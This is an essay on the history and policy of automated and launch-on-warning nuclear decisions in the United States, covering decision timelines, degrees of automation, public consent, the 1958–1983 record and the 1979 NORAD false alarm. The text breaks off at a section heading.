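# Automated nuclear launch decisions and the public's say over them

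## How a nuclear launch decision is made and what can be automated

In an automated nuclear launch, computers fire nuclear weapons based on sensor data and preset rules, with no person deciding at that moment. The idea dates from the Cold War, when missiles cut the time between the first sign of an attack and the first explosion from hours to half an hour or less. Planners in the United States and the Soviet Union feared that their leaders would have no time to order a counterattack, and both countries considered letting computers trigger one, or do everything except trigger it. Critics objected that warning computers make mistakes. Some added that no government should deploy such a system until its people or their representatives have agreed to it.

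A nuclear command system comprises the people, procedures, computers and communications through which a government controls and launches its nuclear weapons. The American one is the best documented. It has about 250 ground, space and airborne parts, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must always get a president's order through, and it must never let a weapon go off by accident or without that order. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls this double requirement "always/never". The two demands conflict because every check that might catch a mistaken launch also slows one the president has ordered.

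### From detection to launch

A long-range missile's engines burn for several minutes after lift-off, and infrared satellites can detect the heat from more than 20,000 miles away. In *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that such satellites could count the launches, tell missile types apart by brightness and give a rough idea of where the missiles were heading. They could not show which targets the attacker had chosen to spare, which is the best clue to the attacker's intentions. Ground radars detect the missiles later, in mid-flight.

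*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes three checks that American procedure requires on a warning of attack. Human analysts interpret the data and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must agree. Officers then hold a conference to assess the threat.

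*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a timeline for the whole decision chain, assuming that Russia fires only land-based missiles. Blair stood watch over fifty Minuteman missiles in Montana in the early 1970s and later became a leading critic of quick launch.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust plumes and alert the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
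| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | A Pentagon duty officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president picks an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
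| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the order to the crews |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The radar evidence arrives after the briefing, so the president starts deliberating with only the satellite evidence. The president alone decides whether to launch. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a separate primer on launch authority. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, even if the alarm proves false.

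Missiles launched from submarines can leave even less time to decide. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a missile from a submarine close to shore could hit a coastal target such as Washington in five to ten minutes and the central United States in eight to fifteen. On Blair's timeline, the first warhead could land before the briefing ended. A U.S. Senate committee print of 1979–80 warned that such missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts that the rest of the process depends on.

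Estimates of how much of the half hour the president has to decide vary with what the analyst counts. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the national authorities would have less than fifteen minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Blair gives about six minutes, the figure President Reagan also used. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles, which leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh alternatives.

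### Why missiles in silos create pressure to fire early

The time pressure comes mainly from missiles in fixed silos, whose locations the enemy knows. Chambers and colleagues note that the United States can detect warheads heading for its silos and cannot move the missiles out of the way, but can fire them before the warheads land. A president who waits may lose them. Submarines on patrol don't create the same pressure, because an enemy cannot at present find them reliably. Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, but they can take off on warning and their commanders can recall them. Advisers on the National Security Council's Planning Board drew this contrast between bombers and missiles in 1960, in a paper that the National Security Archive (2019) has published. They doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone.

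The strength of this pressure is disputed. Chambers and colleagues argue that if an attack threatened only some silos, the president could wait, because hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. Only a massive strike on the whole force, which they consider extremely unlikely, would require a decision within minutes. The U.S. Department of Defense took a similar position in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which kept the ability to launch during an attack but denied relying on it, and described American forces as able to withstand a first strike. That was the last formal review, and the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

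Blair instead sees the weakness in the command system. Submarines might survive for months, but he expected the network that carries their orders to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. If he is right, a leader whose weapons are well hidden may still want to fire early, for fear of losing the ability to give orders. He also quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who thought that the procedures "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" whatever the stated policy. Butler's experience gives his testimony weight, but he was describing the system as it stood around the end of the Cold War.

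### One warning, three responses

Suppose that at 3:00 a.m. satellites report two hundred missiles rising from Russia, with the first warheads due at 3:30.

Under launch on warning, the president gives the order at 3:17 and the American missiles are leaving their silos by 3:22, before anything has exploded. This saves the missiles from destruction if the attack is real, but it means the United States has started a nuclear war if the sensors are wrong.

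"Launch under attack" may mean the same as "launch on warning". According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms during the Cold War as a launch between detection and the first impact, but the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation of the attack. Phillips notes in *No Launch on Warning* that many people take it to mean firing as soon as the first warhead has exploded. In that case, the president waits for the first reported explosion, near 3:30, and then fires the weapons that survived the opening salvo.

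Under retaliation after ride-out, the United States does not fire during the attack. If 3:30 passes and nothing explodes, the alarm was false and no retaliation follows. If the warheads do arrive, the president or a successor strikes back later with the submarines and any other forces that survive. The drawback is that the country absorbs the attack before it responds. *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that any nuclear explosion on American soil would be a catastrophe.

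Phillips, a physician and disarmament campaigner, thought that drawback acceptable. Waiting for a detonation guarantees that a false alarm cannot start a war, and it requires new standing orders rather than new hardware. To illustrate the danger of leaving the policy unchanged, he calculated that if one alarm a year carries a 1 per cent risk of a mistaken launch, the chance of at least one such launch in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. He acknowledged that the 1 per cent is an assumption, and the calculation shows only how a small risk accumulates.

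The main argument for keeping the quick option is deterrence. An attacker who knows that the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive has less reason to attack, and Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option for that reason. They also stress that a president short of time might err either way, including by failing to fire when firing would have prevented further strikes. The choice depends mainly on how one weighs a deliberate Russian attack on the whole American force against a mistaken launch. They rate both as very improbable, and there is no track record for either from which to estimate a rate.

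### When nobody can reach the president

In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States could buy sensors, command posts and radio links that the Soviet Union would find almost impossible to disable, but that no amount of spending could guarantee a competent leader would be reachable during the few minutes that mattered. The study mentioned two ways around this problem. The government could give people other than the president authority to launch in certain circumstances, or it could decide in advance how to respond to a given kind of attack and have that response, "so to speak, 'wired into'" the missile system.

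The first of these is predelegation, which the United States practised for decades. By Blair's account, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan let senior commanders order nuclear strikes if an enemy's use of nuclear weapons was confirmed and the commanders could not reach the country's leaders. Those commanders passed the authority further down, including to the general aboard Looking Glass, an airborne command post that circled over the American heartland at all hours. The arrangement eased the pressure to launch on warning, because the United States could still have retaliated if the president were killed. It also gave unelected officers the power to start an all-out nuclear exchange. Blair says the authority was withdrawn in about 1993, under President Clinton. His evidence is conversations with retired generals and confirmation from Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry.

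Predelegation still leaves a person to decide. Wiring in the response does not, though there are several stages on the way to that point.

### Degrees of automation

The lowest degree of automation is detection. Satellites, radars and computers have done this work since the 1960s and 1970s, and people interpret the data. The next degree is recommendation, usually called decision support, in which software assesses the attack, predicts its targets or ranks the possible replies, while a person formally decides. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Pentagon was developing such a tool to give presidents a clearer picture than a voice conference can.

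A larger change is to have a machine count down and fire unless someone vetoes the launch. A dead telephone line or a hesitant president would then lead to a launch, whereas under decision support either would prevent one, even if the person had the same screen and the same number of minutes. The most automated option is a system that executes operations without human input, which Cortino and Murphy call autonomous command and control. Accounts differ on how close the Soviet Union's Perimeter system came to this.

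"Human in the loop" means that no launch can happen unless a person decides on it at the time. Only the first two degrees can satisfy this condition. The U.S. Department of Defense promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The promise covers the warning analysts as well as the launch crews. It does not specify how much time or evidence any of them must have, so the phrase can mislead. A launch crew's two officers are in the loop, but their task is to check that a code is valid. Blair recalls that he could not have known whether an order really came from the president.

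A president with two minutes and one screen may add little to an automated rule that orders a launch whenever satellites and radars both report an attack with high confidence. The president improves on that rule only by sometimes refusing to launch when it would, and by usually being right to refuse. This requires evidence that the rule leaves out, and time to use it. If the screen shows only the output of the same sensors, the president's main additional evidence is a sense of whether an attack is plausible at all.

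That sense can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warning system produces a convincing false alarm on one day in ten thousand, and that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A convincing alarm on an ordinary day is then false about 99 times in 100. In a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a hundred, the same alarm is real about 99 times in 100. A president who knows how likely an attack is that day can therefore judge an alarm better than a rule based only on sensor data. But this advantage shrinks in a crisis, when alarms are most dangerous, because leaders who expect an attack are, as Blair warns, predisposed to believe the warning.

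Blair describes launch on warning as a prepared script that "turns humans into virtual automatons". One of his examples suggests that the people in the chain helped most when they departed from the script. In the two most frightening American false alarms, he writes, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the prescribed three, and lost their jobs for it. Chambers and colleagues object to the comparison with a conveyor belt. They write that a launch is one possible outcome and never the default, that a president may always decline, and that recent changes have made the emergency conference more of a conversation. The freedom to decline separates the American system from an automatic one, but it is less certain that a president could use it well in six minutes. Blair reports that officials who play the president in exercises still complain that the procedure "jams"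 them into deciding too soon.

### Deploying a system and deciding to fire

Nobody could consult the public, or even Congress, while missiles were in the air. The Congressional Research Service finds that even people who dispute the president's sole authority in other circumstances agree on this. But governments take years, in peacetime, to decide whether to put a quick-launch or automated system into service, and the decision involves contracts, budgets and written procedures. The Office of Technology Assessment insisted that doctrine and procedure shape such a system more than technology does, and that choosing among the possible procedures was a matter for "the highest levels of political authority".

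The more of a launch decision is built into a system before it is deployed, the less people have left to decide when a launch is being considered. If the machine can fire without human approval, the decision to deploy it is the last one a human makes. Deciding who may take a country into nuclear war then means deciding who may switch the machine on.

The public could have a say in deployment by several routes. The most direct is legislation, which can forbid a type of system or set conditions for its use. Several bills before Congress would restrict a president's first use of nuclear weapons, though a limit on first use would not by itself rule out a quick reply to a reported attack. Legislators can also influence deployment through budgets, and have had the chance to do so. In 1981, when Congress was deciding how to protect the new MX missile, the Congressional Research Service (1981) described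 nine proposals to members, including launching on warning of attack. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the equipment to support this would cost billions of dollars, while the other ways of basing the missile would cost tens of billions. A legislature that looked only at price therefore had a reason to favour the riskier posture.

Courts could rule on whether the executive has the authority to deploy an automated launch system. Citizens could vote on deployment in a referendum. A citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate, could advise a parliament or make a binding decision.

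All of these depend on disclosure, since people cannot agree to a posture they have not heard of. The record of disclosure is mixed. When Congress ordered the 2019 study of presidential decision time, it required an unclassified version. But in the mid-1980s, when Blair wrote a report on launch on warning for the Office of Technology Assessment, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confiscated it and defied a congressional demand for its return. The National Security Archive, which has spent years getting documents on the subject from the government, had still not found a copy in 2019.

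## How launch on warning entered American war plans, 1958 to 1983

American officials discussed launch on warning, mostly in secret, for two decades before they wrote it into the war plan. Historians can now follow the discussion through thirty-four documents that the National Security Archive has published, in which no single decision stands out. The Air Force acquired missiles that could leave their silos within seconds, then satellites that could detect the start of an attack. Launch crews were rehearsing launch on warning years before a defence secretary made it an official option.

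### An idea ahead of its sensors

In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked President Eisenhower for an agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey of the State Department reasoned that nobody could stop to consult if bombs were already falling, but that if sensors had picked up an attack on its way, "there might be time" for the allies to ask whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. Fearey assumed that a government might fire on a sensor report, although the United States had not yet deployed its missile-warning radars.

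A year later Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on the President's Science Advisory Committee, told Eisenhower why this might be desirable. Infrared sensors that detected Soviet missiles at launch would leave time to ready the American ones "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". The committee liked the principle but doubted that MIDAS, the warning satellite the Air Force was planning, could overcome its technical problems.

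In 1960, civilian planners raised lasting objections to launch on warning. NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, wanted missiles "ready to react two to five minutes after warning". Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, asked why they would need "instant reaction" if, as Norstad also wanted, the force could survive an attack. The National Security Council's Planning Board had doubts about firing missiles that nobody could recall. Radars then under construction would give fifteen minutes' warning at best, and the board did not expect those warnings to be reliable enough. It wanted a dependable network of bomb alarms to report actual hits. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, reads this as tacit support for launch under attack, meaning firing only after an explosion.

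In November 1961 Robert McNamara, who had become defence secretary that year, wrote to Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and many of the early Atlas missiles. Burr is sceptical, since liquid-fuelled missiles of that generation could take up to fifteen minutes to react. During the Kennedy years McNamara also reportedly lost his temper with General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development and had defended MIDAS as a means of launching on warning. McNamara told him that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. The story comes from one witness, Jack Ruina, in a later interview, and no written version of Schriever's argument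 has surfaced. McNamara did refuse to deploy MIDAS in August 1962, but his reasons were cost, duplication and the protection that hardened silos already gave. His statements to Stennis and Schriever need not conflict, since the first described what the forces could do and the second what he would allow. American policy kept this distinction between capability and intent for the next twenty years.

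In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that the first twenty solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all be launched within thirty seconds.

By 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads in the air over the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. They judged "fire on warning" the best military answer, but "politically unacceptable". They expected the objection to weaken once better sensors and "streamlined national command authority procedures" were available, and they noted that crews would need new safety rules and checklists. The National Security Archive suggests that the political problem was a loss of presidential control. This is a guess, but it is supported by the planners' hope of streamlining the procedures by which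 a president decides.

### From proposal to drill

Launch on warning reached Congress in 1969, when Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of anti-missile defences suggested it as another way to keep missiles from being destroyed in their silos. The Nixon White House wanted the defences and set out to discredit the alternative as "dangerous and irresponsible". Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, wrote talking points for Henry Kissinger to use with newspaper columnists, citing the high rate of false reports from existing sensors. Each side's view of launch on warning followed its view of missile defence. Views on a weapon shaped the argument again in 1981, when supporters of the new MX missile used the danger of a mistaken launch as a reason to buy it.

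The growing Soviet missile force kept launch on warning under consideration. If the Soviet Union fitted its large SS-9 missiles with several accurate warheads each, it could threaten every Minuteman silo. The Defense Department expected this capability by the mid-1970s, and the intelligence agencies expected it somewhat later. In October 1970, Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary known for his hawkish views, saw three options: acquire a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He thought launch on warning was "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis and contrary to all previous policy, but he conceded that the United States might "be forced" into it.

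Others spoke as if the president could already choose to launch on warning. At a meeting of government arms-control advisers in January 1971, Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, said the Soviets would risk an American launch on warning if they fired at U.S. missile silos. Commander James Martin, a naval officer, added that there were "about 20 minutes in there when the President might decide" on one. Days later Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, outlined a restrained version in which the president would launch 200 to 300 missiles at military targets far from cities, though he said he was not recommending it.

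Blair recalled that he practised launching on warning "a hundred times" during his Minuteman service from 1972 to 1974, years before the war plan contained a specific option for it. It is doubtful that the rest of the system could have kept up with crews like his. A Pentagon panel had reported in 1970 that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way until warheads exploded. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas thought simultaneous false alarms from two kinds of sensor were almost impossible, but they were surprised to find that launch crews needed eleven minutes to carry out an order. Blair told the National Security Archive that their information was out of date and that crews took three minutes at most in his day.

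### Build it but do not declare it

In October 1975, Carl Builder and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's main research contractor, recommended that the United States develop the technical means to launch its missiles during an attack, so that no enemy would dare assume it could not. They advised against announcing any such policy, because the idea would be "rigorously opposed as both dangerous and unstable". They would have required strong evidence before a launch, possibly including confirmed explosions on American soil, and did not think the survival of the silos important enough to justify so "awesome" a commitment. They estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

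President Ford's advisers discussed the same theme that December. Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and dangerous. Kissinger replied that the government could set up its command system so that no missile was launched without presidential authority. He and the Pentagon's leaders cared more about keeping Moscow unsure whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets".

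The Air Force proposed a public demonstration in which it would fire a Minuteman missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a satellite warning. This would "add credibility" to official statements that the United States could launch on warning. Wallace Henderson, the official who reviewed the plan, supported it but warned that it "could revive emotional responses in Congress". Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled the demonstration, and the National Security Archive infers that he found it too controversial.

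### Into the war plan

After Harold Brown became President Carter's defence secretary in 1977, his department studied the idea as part of a wider review of nuclear strategy. Murray's *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (1978) included a paper on launch under attack. The Pentagon analysts granted that launch under attack might deter, by making Soviet leaders unsure what a first strike would achieve, but rejected it as a way to keep the missile force effective. The president and every potential successor would need to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass within moments to an equally well-briefed survivor. The analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a ...".

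Leon Sloss, who directed a parallel study of targets for Brown, shared the worry. *Nuclear Targeting Policy*, a summary of his team's findings, warns that in many situations launch under attack would "in effect rule out a real choice by the President", and that relying on it would raise the risk of accidental war. But the team had also found that no plan existed for launching the land-based missiles alone. If a president fired them at their existing targets, they would kill so many Soviet civilians that Moscow would probably strike American cities in return. The team therefore recommended a smaller option, for land-based missiles only, with targets chosen to spare civilians. The recommendations that Brown then took up described this as an interim step to strengthen deterrence, with a target date of 1981 or 1982.

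On 1 October 1979, a new edition of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan, took effect with a launch-under-attack option for the Minuteman force. Sloss had proposed the option for its restraint, but the Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that missiles alone could not meet the plan's objectives. During the 1980s planners added bombers and submarines to the option, and it became one of the plan's major attacks.

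Within days, William Odom, an Army officer and military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, tried to have it withdrawn. He was alarmed by a recent false warning of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the warning came by telephone at four in the morning on 3 October and left him to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have put the president on the line at once, but only with data too uncertain to support a confident decision.

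Five days later, Odom (1979) gave Brzezinski his reasons in *Launch From Under Attack*. The warning system could not reliably show that the silos were under attack, and the Soviets would probably disable it first. The option targeted some conventional forces and Soviet silos that would by then be empty, so he could not see what it would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first American explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind them. Odom also feared a leak, because the government professed to believe in controlling escalation and news of the option would look like an admission of strategic inferiority. The National Security Archive judges that the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

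Carter made the arrangement presidential policy on 25 July 1980 by signing *Presidential Directive/NSC–59* (Office of the Historian). The directive kept the policy "not to rely" on launching after a warning, but it required planners to prepare that option for the president, especially for vulnerable land-based missiles. Odom and General Jasper Welch, who worked on the draft at the White House, considered the planning requirement "operationally a very dangerous thing" and wanted it removed. Brown insisted on keeping it and won, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012).

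Nobody had shown that the option would work. At a White House briefing recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), the Joint Chiefs' analysts warned that a Soviet attack could soon eliminate every major command centre except the Strategic Air Command's airborne posts. In mid-1981 Reagan's Pentagon estimated that, even with American forces on full alert, only 3.5 minutes would pass between the first Soviet submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system. No combination of equipment and procedure would make it possible to assess the attack, decide how to respond and send the order in that time. The Pentagon's analysts rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low". For its first two years, then, the war plan included an option that a president probably could not have used against an attack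 led by submarines. The finding became an important reason for the Reagan administration to improve the command network.

In October 1981 Reagan replaced Carter's directive with National Security Decision Directive 13, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. It repeated that the United States would not rely on launching "in an irrevocable manner" on warning of a missile attack. The word "irrevocable" allowed for bombers, which could be recalled and which Reagan wanted ready to take off on warning. He also wanted Soviet planners to have "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. The wording seems to rule out a settled policy of firing missiles on warning, but it did not remove that option from the war plan.

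### Empty silos as a deterrent

The argument for quick launch is that it could deter an attack on American missile silos. Suppose, for illustration, that a Soviet planner needs two warheads to destroy each of the thousand Minuteman missiles McNamara had settled on. If the Americans ride out the attack, the two thousand warheads destroy most of the force, but if they fire on warning, the warheads hit empty silos while a thousand missiles fly towards the Soviet Union. Even a moderate chance that the silos will be empty makes the attack a poor choice. Brown made a similar argument in a 1971 letter to Kissinger, writing that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a strike on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". He admitted that it was not a "sure tactic" and did not recommend it as doctrine.

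Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, published a fuller proposal in 1979–80, which included aiming the missiles away from Soviet silos. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), he reasoned that Soviet leaders who had struck first would keep their remaining weapons ready to launch as soon as the United States replied. American warheads would take ten to thirty minutes to arrive, too late to destroy those weapons on the ground. Schaefer (1981), in *‘Launch On Warning’*, reports a second reason: missiles aimed away from silos could not serve for an American first strike, so a force built for quick launch would threaten only a country that attacked. Garwin accepted that no safeguards could remove the chance of error and thought the risk worth taking. If Odom described the 1979 option correctly,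 its planners ignored Garwin's approach to targeting and aimed largely at silos.

Nitze and Iklé, who took his objections to the *Washington Post* in June 1980, feared a mistake in a crisis. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief under Carter, championed military electronics and supported the MX, but he said that he could not discuss launch on warning "without breaking into tears", because it "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III". According to a 1979 RAND report, the tactic would let the Soviets control when American missiles flew. K. Wayne Smith, who reviewed Brown's letter for Kissinger, doubted even the deterrent effect, since the capability might push either side into acting too soon in a crisis.

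The case for quick launch depends largely on how likely Soviet leaders were to attack the silos. Even a strike that destroyed every silo would have left the submarines and the bombers that got away, as Kissinger pointed out in 1975, and the RAND analysts writing that year thought fears of such a strike were exaggerated. If the submarines already deterred an attack, quick launch added little protection, while the danger of a mistaken launch remained just as great. Garwin's proposal is more persuasive if Soviet leaders might have gambled on destroying the silos and then daring the president to retaliate against cities.

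### Uncertainty in Moscow and at home

Deliberate ambiguity was meant to deter the Soviet Union without adding to the risk of an accident. Deterrence depends on what Soviet planners think the United States might do, while the risk of an accident depends on what a president would actually do when an alarm came. In principle, a president could privately decide to wait and still benefit from Soviet doubts. Carter's staff wanted to exploit those doubts. In *Nuclear Employment PD*, Odom and Welch (1980) drafted a note to Carter explaining that Brown could mention the new directive in public and private "to complicate Soviet planning".

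To keep the Soviets in doubt, crews had to drill, planners had to assign targets, and missiles had to stand ready. The problem was that all of this would be in place during a false alarm, whatever the president had decided. The doubts might also make Soviet leaders quicker to fire. Gerard Smith, by then the chief American arms negotiator, concluded in 1970 that a mistaken Soviet belief in an American launch-on-warning policy would bring more danger than bargaining advantage. He told the Soviets that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had publicly expressed the hope that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy, though an administration did so in 1979.

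Keeping launch on warning secret from Moscow also kept it secret from Americans, and some officials wanted secrecy for that reason. RAND expected opposition to a declared policy, Henderson worried about Congress, and Odom worried about public perceptions. Officials were secretive about other parts of the war plan too. When Brzezinski's committee considered changing China's place in it in April 1979, Brown estimated that about a hundred people would know the details. Brzezinski thought they should design the best plans and worry afterwards about how to explain them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979). Carter's 1980 directive went only to the vice president and the defence secretary, though Odom and Welch's May draft had also listed the secretary of state as a recipient. Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, learned of the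 directive from the newspapers. Reporters obtained much of its content that August, but not the clause on launch on warning.

Citizens could still argue about launch on warning. Officials had said publicly that a capability existed, and Garwin and Iklé debated the idea in print. But people outside government did not know that the option was already in the war plan. In September 1981, two years after it was added, the Congressional Research Service was still presenting launch on warning to Congress as a proposal, and McNamara was still arguing against it in the *New York Times* in February 1983. The 1979 option was not officially confirmed until Burr published a document in 2001. The clause in Carter's directive became public in 2012 and the full text of Reagan's directive in 2018; an earlier release of the National Security Council's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy* had withheld all but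 two sentences. Congress did legislate to keep the missiles on alert. Burr notes that from 1996 the law barred presidents from taking the missile force off alert on their own authority.

### Did it leave the decision "entirely to machines"?

The public debate got launch on warning wrong. In late 1981, the peace activist Virginia Schaefer wrote in the magazine *Science for the People* that the policy would leave the decision to fire "entirely to machines". In her next sentence she acknowledged that most versions gave the president, or someone acting for him, a "yes-no" choice. She also believed that the missiles would be aimed at cities and that the Pentagon was still rejecting the idea.

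The declassified documents contradict Schaefer on the role of machines, because they repeatedly describe a person giving the order. The Joint Chiefs defined launch under attack as an execution of the war plan by the "National Command Authorities", a term that covers the president and the defence secretary. Odom and Welch used its initials in their draft of the 1980 clause, but the version Carter signed gives the option to "the President" instead. Under the American plan the missiles stayed in their silos unless someone ordered the launch, so Schaefer was wrong to call the president's part a veto. Because of predelegation, someone other than the president could give that order. Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, was more accurate in predicting that the Pentagon would never fully automate the launch and would instead make its procedures for judging and answering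 a warning ever smoother.

Further on, Schaefer argued more convincingly that a president would have no time to make a technically or politically informed choice. Officials had said much the same in secret. Martin's 1971 figure of twenty minutes was for an attack by land-based missiles. Odom's 1979 figure was four or five minutes for a single submarine missile, and the 3.5 minutes of 1981 had to cover assessment, decision and transmission together. These figures describe different attacks, so they do not show a steady decline, but in the worst cases a president would have had very little time to decide. Sloss's team, with full access to the plans, had concluded that the president might have no real choice, which is close to what the campaigners feared. Because of secrecy, Schaefer was badly informed about the targets and the Pentagon's intentions. She warned her readers against a machine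 that, as far as the record shows, no one had built, and she told them that the Pentagon was rejecting an option it had adopted two years earlier.

Gaps in the record limit any verdict. The date when planners first believed they could launch on warning is still classified. Censors have removed nearly all of a Carter-era critique that called the tactic "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective", and they have withheld how soon after the start of an attack the command centres would be destroyed. The most important unknown is whether the option in the 1979 plan required evidence that a warhead had exploded, which Burr could not establish. The Joint Chiefs' definition, which places the launch before the first impact, suggests that it did not. In that case, a false alarm could have been enough to put the option before a president.

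## The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the reliability of warning computers

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed many Soviet missiles that did not exist. The war plan had included a launch-under-attack option for less than six weeks. False missiles appeared again on three days in May and June 1980. The errors arose in the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Each time, officers worked out within minutes that no attack was under way, but an automatic launch system might have relied on the computers' output alone.

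### How warnings reached the commanders

Four command posts assessed warnings in 1980: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the warning satellites and the Pave Paws radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four posts. The other sensors, including the BMEWS radars that watched for land-based missiles, sent theirs only to NORAD, which processed the data and passed on the results. The Strategic Air Command could therefore check NORAD's reports of a submarine-launched attack against data direct from the sensors, but it depended on NORAD for radar evidence of a land-based attack.

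NORAD constantly sent the other posts filler messages to make sure the lines stayed open. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

Officers dealt with unusual data in up to three stages. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the command posts compared their data, and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect aircraft and command posts. The last stage, which nobody had ever convened, was a missile attack conference that would include the president.

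### Test data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing NORAD's new computer system appeared on the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum attached to a note by Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the "doomsday plane", a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

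According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed within a minute that something was wrong with the data. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles. The conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed between the first test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with either account.

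Sources also disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but his denial deserves some weight because he readily reported the following June that crews had started bomber engines.

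Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the data came from software under test and entered the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported four months later that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds.

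### The faulty chip

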